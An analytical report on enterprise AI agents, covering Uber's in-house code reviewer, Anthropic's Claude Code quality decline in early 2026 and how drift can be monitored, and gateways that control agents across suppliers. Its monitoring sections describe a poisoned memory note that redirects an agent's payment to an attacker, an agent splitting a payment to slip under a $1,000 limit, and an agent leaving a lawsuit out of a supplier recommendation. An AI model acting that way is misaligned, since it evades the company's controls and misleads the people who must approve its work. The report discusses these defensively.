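Uber's other AI statistics have the same gap. Orosz (2026) noted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that the Uber engineers who used AI most submitted 52 percent more changes than the others, but that Uber's presentation did not cover product quality. According to Brezak Brkan's *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents*, Uber's director of engineering said such figures measure activity, not business outcomes. In May, Uber's chief operating officer told Fortune (2026) that it was very hard to connect AI use with more useful features for customers.

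The share of comments acted on will also become a less useful measure of comment quality as agents write more of the code. An agent will work through a hundred trivial comments, most of which an engineer would ignore. Bond warned that an agent may even follow a wrong comment, then reverse the change after another review. The share could therefore rise just because agents follow comments more readily than engineers do.

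### Why Uber didn't buy a reviewer

Roy Choudhary and colleagues gave three reasons for building uReview in-house. Most outside products required customers to keep their code on GitHub, while Uber used Phabricator. The outside tools Uber tried on its own code raised too many false or trivial alarms and couldn't connect to its internal systems. uReview's AI costs were also about a tenth of what outside companies typically charged.

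The GitHub reason is temporary, because Uber is now moving to GitHub. The trial is more persuasive, since Uber tested the tools on the code it needed to review, but Uber doesn't name the tools or give their scores in the post. At the time, uReview had access to Uber's coding rules, but not to past changes, database designs or technical documents. The cost comparison covers only AI costs, not the salaries of the people who built and maintain uReview.

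Uber's more recent reasons have more to do with control. Bond and Ketkar said that Uber wanted agents to get the same review while writing code as people get when they submit it. It also wanted risky changes to get more scrutiny and security reviews to run automatically on every change. Uber has hundreds of teams and already keeps a record of which team owns which code. An outside product would have needed its own copy of that record.

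Hart's argument about ownership applies here. When early users complained about noisy comments or missed security checks, Uber's engineers tested a remedy and released it within a day. They didn't have to negotiate with a supplier or wait for other customers to want the same thing. However, the people who built the reviewer also decide how to measure its success and which results to publish. uReview can run outside companies' reviewers alongside its own, so Uber can check whether building its own is still worthwhile, but it hasn't published the results of that comparison.

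### What else Uber had to build

uReview is one of close to a dozen internal systems that Uber has built to deal with agents' code. ZenML's *Building Internal AI Agent Infrastructure for Software Development at Scale* (2026), a summary of Orosz's reporting by a company that sells AI infrastructure, describes several. Code Inbox sends each change to a suitable reviewer. Autocover writes more than 5,000 tests a month, Shepherd manages large migrations from one technology to another, and Minion runs coding agents in the background. Code Inbox also estimates how risky a change is, so that reviewers know where to take more care.

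Other systems control what agents can reach. *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (Medisetty and Huda, 2026) describes a gateway that handles more than 100 million requests to models a day. It removes over 20 types of personal information and records the user, team and project behind each request. A second gateway gives agents access to internal and outside tools, and lets Uber enforce permissions in one place.

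These systems need continuing work. Bond and Ketkar found that teams could quickly get Claude to write a set of review instructions from their past reviews. Running those instructions across the company with consistent quality and at low cost took many rounds of adjustment by the uReview team and the teams that had written them. A company that bases its budget for such a system on a good first prototype will probably budget too little.

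### When building costs less

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on size. Suppose a vendor charges $400 per developer per year. An in-house reviewer needs four engineers, who cost $360,000 each per year, and $40 of model use per developer per year. That $40 is a tenth of the vendor's price, in line with Uber's claim.

| Annual cost | 200 developers | 5,000 developers |
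|---|---|---|
| Buying | $80,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Building: engineers | $1,440,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Building: model use | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Building: total | $1,448,000 | $1,640,000 |

With 200 developers, building costs 18 times as much as buying. With 5,000, it saves $360,000 a year, though hiring a fifth engineer would use up the whole saving. If *F* is the annual cost of the team, *p* the vendor's price per developer and *m* the company's own model cost per developer, the two options cost the same when the number of developers is

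*F* / (*p* − *m*) = 1,440,000 / 360 = 4,000.

A company with 3,000 developers, roughly Uber's size, would pay $360,000 a year more to build a code reviewer than to buy one. At these prices, better reviews and more control would have to justify Uber's decision to build. Preventing a single outage might save that much, so the lack of figures on production defects matters.

A different pricing method could reverse the result. At $15 a review, the low end of Anthropic's price range for Claude Code Review, 10,000 reviews a week would cost $7.8 million a year.

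### Surveys on building and buying

*The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) of the MIT-linked Project NANDA, contains the best-known comparison of building and buying AI tools. They argued that companies do better when they buy. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They asked executives whether their companies mainly built AI tools, worked with outside partners or did both, and how many trials had led to full use. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and internal projects 33 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that internal projects succeeded "only one-third as often", but these figures show they succeeded about half as often.

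Even the corrected comparison is uncertain. The researchers say they lacked precise data on how many projects companies had started, which they would need to calculate success rates. A chart in the same report presents nearly identical numbers as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates. The researchers believe companies attempted far more internal projects than partnerships. If so, and if internal projects made up a third of all deployments, their success rate was less than half that of partnerships. They also caution that companies that choose partners may differ in skill or willingness to take risks from those that build in-house.

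Project NANDA has a stake in the subject because it develops infrastructure for networks of agents, and the report promotes that infrastructure. Critics have concentrated on the report's more famous claim, that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report gives no data to support this claim.

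*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reports much more positive results from a survey of about 800 senior decision-makers at large US companies. Three in four reported positive returns on generative AI. Wharton Human-AI Research sponsored the survey, and the consulting firm GBK Collective conducted it. Respondents in IT said that 30 percent of their generative AI technology budgets went to internal research and development. That suggests many companies were building something themselves, but not that their systems worked better than bought ones. Among vice presidents and above, 81 percent reported a positive return, compared with 69 percent of middle managers.

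Later surveys seem to disagree about whether buying or building is more popular. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that benefits when companies buy from start-ups, reported in December 2025 that companies bought 76 percent of their AI applications, up from 53 percent in 2024. The Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reported that 56 percent of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications. Both results could be right, because Menlo counted AI systems, while Futurum, which sells research to technology companies, asked about preferences for software in general.

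Many companies use both ready-made agents and agents they build themselves. Anthropic, which sells models that both kinds may run on, surveyed more than 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. According to DZone, 47 percent combined the two, 21 percent used only ready-made agents and 20 percent built all of theirs.

These surveys cover AI products or software in general, not the controls on agents. A company may sensibly buy an agent and build the system that checks it, as Uber did. The evidence about reviewers themselves is mostly individual companies' accounts. According to Orosz's *New trend*, Cloudflare, Faire and HubSpot also built their own reviewers after finding that this worked better than a vendor's product. Engineers who build a reviewer have more reason to write about it than those content with one they bought, so such accounts probably make building look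 more successful than it usually is.

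## The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026: who notices when an agent changes

A company that buys an agent usually also gets whatever changes the supplier makes to it. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that made its work worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published on 23 April, explains all three.

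The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the problems lay in the harness, not the models. Companies whose own software called the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected.

### What Anthropic changed

Claude Code's reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found that Claude thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

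The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that Claude can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of each conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing the whole text again at every turn. The cache expires when the user takes a long break, and the whole text must then be processed again when they resume. According to InfoQ (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, gave the example of a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance if resumed after an hour.

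On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost for users by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it at every turn for the rest of the session instead. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

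The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model. Anthropic instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It added this line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

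Anthropic intended the first and third changes and announced the first. All three could still cause agent drift for a company using Claude Code, because the company had not chosen them.

### Who noticed

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but couldn't at first tell them apart from the usual complaints. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline without a pattern. A network fault also caused errors in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 26 and 27 March, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), just as the reasoning bug went live.

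Users also disagreed about whether Claude had got worse. On 6 April StanAngeloff started a discussion titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many people there said that Claude chose quick hacks, edited files it hadn't read and ignored instructions. Others had noticed nothing, and one suspected that the novelty of a new model had worn off. Another had seen the decline while using Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot, a different coding tool. Anthropic's three changes should not have affected Copilot.

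Even so, Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples with allowing it to find and fix the faults. But *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had initially implied that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

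The Hacker News discussion was about an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who had analysed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had begun to do less research on a problem before acting on it, and that the depth of its thinking had fallen by about 67 percent by late February.

That second finding cannot be due to the changes described in the postmortem, because the earliest came in March. Cherny, replying on Hacker News as bcherny, offered two other explanations. First, Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, and the logs on a user's computer left it out too, so someone analyzing those logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Second, since 9 February Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning. VentureBeat reports that Cherny praised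 Laurenzo's care but disputed the main conclusion.

Much of the audit also appeared to be AI-written, which made StanAngeloff unsure how far to trust it. It covered only one group's work, which may have become harder over the same months. But Cherny's later findings support part of it. Replying to another user as bcherny, he said he had read five transcripts in which the effort setting was high throughout. Claude had made up facts on turns where it did no reasoning, and had been right on turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had given some turns too little reasoning. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so the three causes it lists may not fully explain the decline.

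Nolan also cites measurements by two security companies, but neither shows much about the decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these into one number. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of test tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures suggest Claude's security record had barely changed.

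### Why Anthropic's own tests missed it

Anthropic had more information than anyone else, yet neither its tests nor its employees' daily use initially reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

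The bug got past several human and automated code reviews and the usual software tests. It occurred only in sessions left idle for an hour, a condition that tests are unlikely to cover by chance. Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This partly supports Qodo's argument that reviewers need wide context, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the models raised.

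The tests did detect that medium effort was slightly worse. Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth it, and many customers disagreed. An outside tester could have measured the same loss of quality, but it couldn't have decided for those customers whether the extra speed justified that loss.

Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to improve its code reviewer, which it also sells. It has also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes that might make Claude less capable gradually, after a waiting period. None of these measures gives outsiders a role, and outsiders also can't check Anthropic's explanation of its motives. Nolan reports widespread speculation that the real cause was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its systems but said the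 faults had specific technical causes.

### What fifty tests a day can show

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to AI laboratories, was already running a public tracker of Claude Code's performance, set up after an earlier series of faults at Anthropic in 2025. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and records how many it completes. The tracker runs the same command-line program that customers use, so it can detect changes in the harness as well as the model. On 6 April, while two of the three problems were still in effect, StanAngeloff noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal".

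The number of tasks is a large part of the explanation. Suppose that Claude Code passes 55 percent of such tasks on average. If *p* is the true pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, the measured rate will fall within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true rate about 95 percent of the time. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 50, this margin is 13.8 percentage points. Claude Code could pass 42 percent of its tasks on Monday and 68 percent on Tuesday without having changed at all.

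The tracker uses the same margin of 13.8 points for a single day. For combined results, it uses 4.8 points for a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points for a month (1,400 tasks). If the pass rate is 55 percent, the formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points instead.

If the true rate fell to 50 percent, the daily result would cross the threshold on only about one day in ten. Even with no change, it would cross in one direction or the other once or twice a month by chance.

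To compare two periods properly, a tester has to allow for chance in both. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the pass rates before and after a change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the same 95 percent standard, the number of tasks needed in each period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a fall from 55 to 50 percent, this comes to about 1,560 tasks before the change and as many after it, or about a month for each period at 50 tasks a day. A fall of 3 points would take about 4,330 tasks in each period, or nearly three months each. The word limits lasted four days, in which the tracker would have run only about 200 tasks, so it had no realistic chance of detecting them if they reduced the pass rate by about 3 points.

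Running the same tasks every day makes the results less noisy than these figures suggest. Suppose Claude Code always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 15 and has an even chance on the other 15. The average is still 55 percent, but the daily margin shrinks to 7.6 points because only 15 results can vary. But by reusing the same tasks, the tracker will miss any change that affects only other kinds of work.

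More tests of the same kind would not have caught the reasoning bug, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour and a benchmark that works through each task without a break never pauses that long. One participant in StanAngeloff's discussion worried that a supplier could recognise benchmark tasks and give them its best service. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

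Laurenzo had far more data than a day's run of the tracker produces. If each of the 6,852 sessions had been an independent task with a clear pass or fail, comparing the first half with the second could have detected a drop of about 3.4 points. But sessions seldom have clear results, and those on the same project tend to go well or badly together, so a large set of logs may contain much less information than its size suggests.

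### Drift without an update

An agent can also drift when its supplier changes nothing. During a long run, everything the agent writes becomes part of its later input, so a small mistake or habit can compound. That input also fills up with material that no longer matters.

*Agent Drift* studies this kind of drift in its simulation. It treats an agent's first 20 interactions as its normal behaviour and compares later ones with them. An index combines 12 measures, such as which tools the agent chooses, how long its answers are and how often a person has to step in. The method reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 (1 is perfect stability) for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

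In 847 simulated workflows, the first signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The projected 42 percent fall comes from comparing stable agents, which completed 87.3 percent of their tasks, with drifted ones, which completed 50.6 percent. This comparison is simulated and also partly circular, because the index counts human interventions. Agents that need more interventions are therefore more likely to be classed as drifted, and the paper then reports that drifted agents need more interventions. For a deployer, the paper's most useful suggestion is that a test of fewer than 50 turns may end before slow changes appear.

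Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and a bad note can affect every task that uses it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consults five stored notes while booking a flight. One ordinary-looking note directs the payment to an attacker, while a harmless one looks more suspicious to a filter that examines only the text. The reliable way to find the harmful note is to neutralise each note in turn and rerun the rest of the task, but five reruns before every action would be too slow for a working agent.

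DriftGuard does the reruns in advance. For each note, it records whether neutralising it changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or let a failing task succeed. A smaller model is then trained to predict these results from what is known before the agent acts, so a live system can score every note without reruns. In tests on several agents and sets of attacks, Pan and colleagues report that DriftGuard identified harmful notes accurately and was fast enough for live use. However, they trained it only on cases in which a language model had neutralised the note cleanly, and the notes in a working agent may be harder to neutralise cleanly. Because DriftGuard looks for harmful notes, it would not detect a supplier's new default setting.

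Changes in the systems around an agent can also cause drift. Suppose the furniture shop's warehouse software starts shortening delivery notes and cuts "only after 6 p.m." before the agent reads them. The agent and the warehouse software both report success, but the customer isn't at home when the sofa arrives.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, look for such breaks by measuring how much each message helps to predict the one that follows. If *H* stands for uncertainty, measured in bits, their score for a message is

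1 − *H*(next message | previous message and this one) / *H*(next message | previous message).

A score of 0 means that the message gives no further help in predicting what comes next, and 1 means that it fully determines what comes next. When the researchers swapped messages for others from the same conversation, the score typically fell by 87 to 92 percent, so it responds to breaks in the connection between messages. But their conversations contained no real faults, and all 58 between a person and a language model came from one author. The researchers say they have not yet shown that the method can detect drift in a working system.

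### What each kind of monitoring could have caught

The postmortem suggests a much cheaper way to detect a supplier's changes than running thousands of tests. All three changes altered the requests that Claude Code sent to the model. The first changed the effort setting, the second repeatedly instructed the API to discard old reasoning, and the third added a sentence to the system prompt. A company that kept full copies of these requests, for example at a gateway, could have compared them from one day to the next.

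| Change | Public tracker | Copies of requests | Results of the company's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort (34 days) | Visible after about a month if the pass rate fell by 5 points | New setting visible on the first day | Visible with enough similar tasks |
| Lost reasoning (15 days) | Invisible unless a test includes a long break | Repeated deletions visible in affected sessions | Visible as repeated work after breaks |
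| Word limits (4 days) | Too small and brief to detect | New sentence visible on the first day | Too small and brief for most companies |

It is hard to know which differences matter. Between 10 and 20 April, Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists releases on 17 and 18 April, one of which changed the program that runs when a user starts Claude Code. Someone would have had to notice one sentence about word counts among all these changes and guess that it would make Claude Code write worse code. Frequent releases are also a problem for anyone who certifies an agent, because the settings described in a February certificate would have changed by April.

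Inspecting requests also does not reveal faults on the supplier's side. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report of a bug that lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September 2025. A customer could have sent the same request before and during that period and received a worse answer the second time. Detecting such a fault requires testing the answers, which a public tracker does without relying on the supplier or the customer. A tracker works best for large, lasting declines on standard tasks.

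A monitoring firm could compare requests for many customers, so customers wouldn't each need someone to read every update. It could also combine their results. If fifty customers each ran 30 tasks a day, it would have 1,500 daily results, almost as many as the tracker collects in a month. But someone would have to judge whether each task had succeeded, and the mix of tasks would change from day to day. In its account, Anthropic credits its users with finding the faults and doesn't mention a commercial monitor, so the case is no evidence that buying one would have helped.

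A company's own records are best at showing changes that matter only to that company. If the furniture shop's agent normally refunds 5 percent of the customers who write in, the shop would need about 430 emails from before a change and 430 from after it to reliably detect a rise to 10 percent. It may receive that many in a few weeks. The records alone won't show whether refunds rose because the agent changed or because a supplier sent faulty tables. To find out, the shop could keep a set of old emails whose right responses it knows and run them again after each update, leaving at least one conversation idle for more than an hour.

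## Controlling agents from several suppliers at once

Large companies often buy agents from several suppliers, each with its own controls. An agent that closes sales may pass work to another supplier's agent that records revenue, and neither supplier sees the whole job. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) uses an unnamed technology company to illustrate how this can go wrong. Acciarri and Sullivan both work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls.

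### A sale that passes every check

The company uses a Salesforce agent to find customers and quote prices, an Oracle agent to record revenue, an SAP agent to buy outside services, and a Workday agent to manage pay, including commissions. Each platform's security team approved its own agent's permissions. Nothing seemed wrong for nine months, until an internal audit compared commissions with profits by hand and found 87 deals where the commission was larger than the profit left after outside costs.

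Acciarri and Sullivan don't give figures for a single deal, but an example with invented ones shows how this could happen. Suppose company policy is that commission must never exceed the profit on a deal. The Salesforce agent sells a contract for $100,000, and the company's own costs are $60,000.

| Agent | What it does | What it may do | Profit on the deal so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Quotes $100,000 | Quote up to $150,000 | $40,000 |
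| Oracle | Records $100,000 of revenue | Record revenue from signed contracts | $40,000 |
| SAP | Orders $32,000 of outside services | Order up to $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Workday | Pays a 10 percent commission, $10,000 | Pay the rates in the commission plan | −$2,000 |

Every agent stays within its limits, but the company breaks its own policy and loses $2,000. The Workday agent calculates the commission from the price and has no information about the SAP order.

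Companies usually guard against dangerous combinations of powers through segregation of duties. For example, the person who approves a new supplier shouldn't also be able to pay it. Each platform in PwC's example checked for such conflicts and found none, because the conflicting powers were split across platforms.

Four clerks or four ordinary programs following the same rules could have paid the same commission. Agents make the problem more likely because they can complete every step without anyone looking at the deal as a whole. The company could have run the auditors' comparison every week, or held back each commission until all the costs were in, so it may not have needed to buy a product. A product that checks actions as they happen is worth more when a mistake, such as a payment to a thief, is hard to reverse.

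### How a cross-supplier gateway works

A company first needs an inventory of its agents. Acciarri and Sullivan include agents that staff build for themselves with simple tools. The IT department may not know about these agents.

Each agent needs its own identity, similar to an employee's login, and preferably a named person responsible for it. If four agents share a login, rules can't treat them differently and logs can't show which one acted. A valid login identifies an agent but, as OpenAI points out in its security guidance for businesses, doesn't authorise everything the agent might do with it.

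The gateway therefore checks each tool call against the company's rules. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of an agent with a tool that refunds customers. The rule permits any caller to use the tool through one particular gateway if the amount is under $1,000. In Cedar, the language AWS uses for such rules, the condition on the amount is `context.input.amount < 1000`.

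The gateway checks each of the agent's refund requests against the rule, passing a $500 request to the refund tool and refusing a $2,000 one. It also refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. This check doesn't rely on a language model, so a prompt injection that manipulates the agent doesn't change the limit.

Someone still has to write the rule correctly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. To help find such mistakes, AWS lets companies run a new rule in a log-only mode, which records the rule's decisions without enforcing them.

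For riskier actions, a person can make the decision. Docker's *Audit record reference* describes a system that can allow an action, refuse it or ask a user to approve it, and records the user's answer. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for a report that recommends starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), the report also warns that some teams stop asking for permission if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. Staff who have to approve hundreds of refunds a day might likewise start approving them without reading them.

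Finally, the gateway logs its decision. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows a refusal that a test gateway logged on 5 December 2025. The logged reason is "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", with a note that no policy had determined the result, meaning that no rule permitted the call. The entry also records the time, the gateway, the customer's account and two reference numbers.

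The entry doesn't include the agent, the tool or the amount. An investigator would have to use the reference numbers to look for them in other records. Docker's sample entry for a refused action is more informative about people, since it includes the user's name, email address and employer.

An investigator reconstructing the sale in PwC's example would need entries from all four platforms with the same deal number. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers like this because each platform records only its own part of the transaction.

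### What a gateway can't see

AWS's refund rule applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total an agent can refund over several requests. An agent could refund $5,000 in ten parts of $500 without breaking the rule. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a similar example of an agent with a $1,000 payment limit that splits a $5,000 payment into five parts.

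A gateway that keeps running totals could prevent this. Forrester describes products that link each payment to an invoice and allow only one payment per invoice. The same approach might catch an agent that has permission to open individual customer records but copies 200 of them into a new database. It might also help when five agents each message the same customer on one day and company policy allows only one message in total. These problems are largely a matter of counting, provided someone has written the right rule and every agent uses the same customer number, although Forrester considers them unsolved.

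PwC's example is harder because the numbers are in different systems. The gateway would have to check that

commission ≤ price − own costs − outside services.

With the invented figures, the right-hand side is $8,000, so the gateway would stop the $10,000 commission. But if the Workday agent acted before the SAP agent had ordered the outside services, the right-hand side would be $40,000 and the gateway would allow the commission. The rule works only if the gateway can also confirm that all the costs have been recorded.

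A gateway also can't check actions that bypass it. For example, a Salesforce agent may change a Salesforce record entirely within Salesforce. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which compares 23 products using their public documentation, warns that a product may be able to list AI systems across a company but control only some of them.

Forrester's main criticism is that most companies control what surrounds an agent, such as its passwords, tool calls and approvals, but not its reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest hosting service that meets the company's requirements. While researching the options, the agent starts giving more weight to speed and recommends a service that costs 40 percent more. In another, an agent gives a manager three good reasons to approve a supplier but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The gateway would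 correctly record the manager's approval.

Agents from outside suppliers make this harder because the buyer doesn't control their code, prompts or tests. Forrester says the buyer instead gets "a capability boundary and a set of claims about behavior". A company could have spotted Anthropic's changes to Claude Code by comparing copies of the requests sent to the model. If an agent runs on its supplier's servers, the customer may not be able to see those requests.

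Some products are meant to control more than individual actions. One kind checks an agent's plan before the agent starts and can block the plan, narrow it or ask a person to decide. This works only if the supplier reveals the plan and the agent follows it. Another kind makes the plan itself and gives the bought agent only single steps, which removes much of the reason for buying an agent that can plan. A few products compare an agent's behaviour while it runs with its usual behaviour and stop it if the difference is too large.

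The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Simple limits are still useful despite these problems. A company can block a $2,000 refund without knowing why an agent attempted it. The AWS report recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". Forrester's criticism matters most for decisions within those limits, such as which supplier to choose, where a bad decision can look much like a good one.

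### Built-in controls, outside products and a company's own gateway

A company can use the controls that come with each platform, buy a product that covers several platforms, or build its own gateway. Many will need a combination.

| | Platform's built-in controls | Outside product | Company's own gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Detailed on the platform, often little beyond it | Several suppliers, where their agents can connect to it | Whatever the company's engineers connect |
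| Delay | Depends on where the check runs | Often an extra trip over the network for each call | Very short if the check runs inside the agent's software |
| Data exposure | The platform already holds most of the data | Another company may handle calls and logs | Data can stay with the company, which must protect it |
| Switching cost | Rules and logs may not work on another platform | Easier to change agents, harder to leave the product | No vendor to leave, but staff must maintain it |

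The main argument for an outside product is that it can cover agents from several suppliers. Cequence (2026), which sells one, says its gateway covers agents' connections to models, tools and other software. According to IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), governance designed for business platforms such as Salesforce's rarely works well on more technical platforms such as AWS's, or vice versa. But some platforms' controls can also cover agents from elsewhere. AWS's gateway can check any agent whose calls go through it, regardless of how developers built the agent.

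Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, argues the opposite. According to CFOtech UK, the company says that a tool added later can watch a running agent but can't influence its design or how updates arrive. This is a good reason for a company that builds its own agents to include controls from the start. It matters less to a company that buys a finished agent, because the buyer has little influence over the design anyway.

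**Delay** from a simple rule check is usually minor. Microsoft (2026) says its open-source toolkit can check an action in less than 0.1 milliseconds because the check runs within the agent's own software. Over a job with 40 tool calls, that would add less than 4 milliseconds, while an outside gateway that took 50 milliseconds per check would add 2 seconds. Neither delay would matter much for a sale that takes weeks, and waiting for a person's approval takes far longer. A company can build Microsoft's toolkit into its own agents, but generally not into an agent that Salesforce runs.

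**Data exposure** is a stronger argument against an outside product. To check the commission in PwC's example, the product would need access to customers' contracts and employees' pay. Even if it doesn't store the full calls, its logs may contain personal information, as Docker's sample log does. Microsoft says its toolkit removes passwords and other secrets from log entries, but the rest of an entry may still be sensitive. A gateway with access to all four platforms is also an attractive target for attackers, as the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 showed.

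A company that runs its own gateway can keep this data private, but an insurer will trust its logs less unless an outside party holds their digital fingerprints.

A company that switches gateways would probably spend longer reconnecting every agent and testing all the rules again than translating the rules. In AWS's system, a rule about a particular tool must also identify a particular gateway, so a company that replaces the gateway has to update the rule. PolicyLayer, which sells a competing gateway, shows a $1,000 refund limit in both Cedar and its own language, and each version is only a few lines long.

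Logs are easier to move if the product supports common formats. Affinidi's *Observability* describes a gateway that can send its records to any monitoring system that accepts a widely used standard. This would let a company keep its records even if it changed gateways or an agent supplier bought the gateway's maker, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo.

For limits on a single agent, it is sensible to start with the platform's built-in controls because the company already has them. A limit that depends on several platforms needs a system connected to all of them. The company in PwC's example could probably build its commission check cheaply, since it involves one comparison between known numbers. An outside product makes more sense for a company with many such checks and few engineers to maintain the connections.

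### How many companies can verify what their agents do?

IDC cites a survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems. More than a third already used agents in finance and accounting. IDC doesn't name the survey or give its sample size, so its reliability is hard to judge.

Other surveys provide more detail, although their questions are narrower or vaguer. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that the research firm EMA carried out for Cequence. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives figures from a survey by EY (2026). Dataconomy covers research by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, and Deloitte carried out its own survey. A Vanson Bourne survey, described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), has the largest sample.

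| Answer | Share | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't detect unauthorised agents | 26% | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | EY, which sells assurance |
| Can't easily produce a full record of an agent's last 30 days | 46% | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence, which sells a gateway |
| Don't report a mature governance model for agents | 79% | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte, which sells advice |
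| Need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue over $500 million | Not named; the article quotes the head of the consultancy Avanade |
| Lack full visibility into AI identities | 92% | 235 senior security leaders at large companies | Saviynt, which sells identity software |

The shares vary so much partly because the questions set different standards. Few large companies could honestly claim full visibility into anything, but many have some way of finding unauthorised agents.

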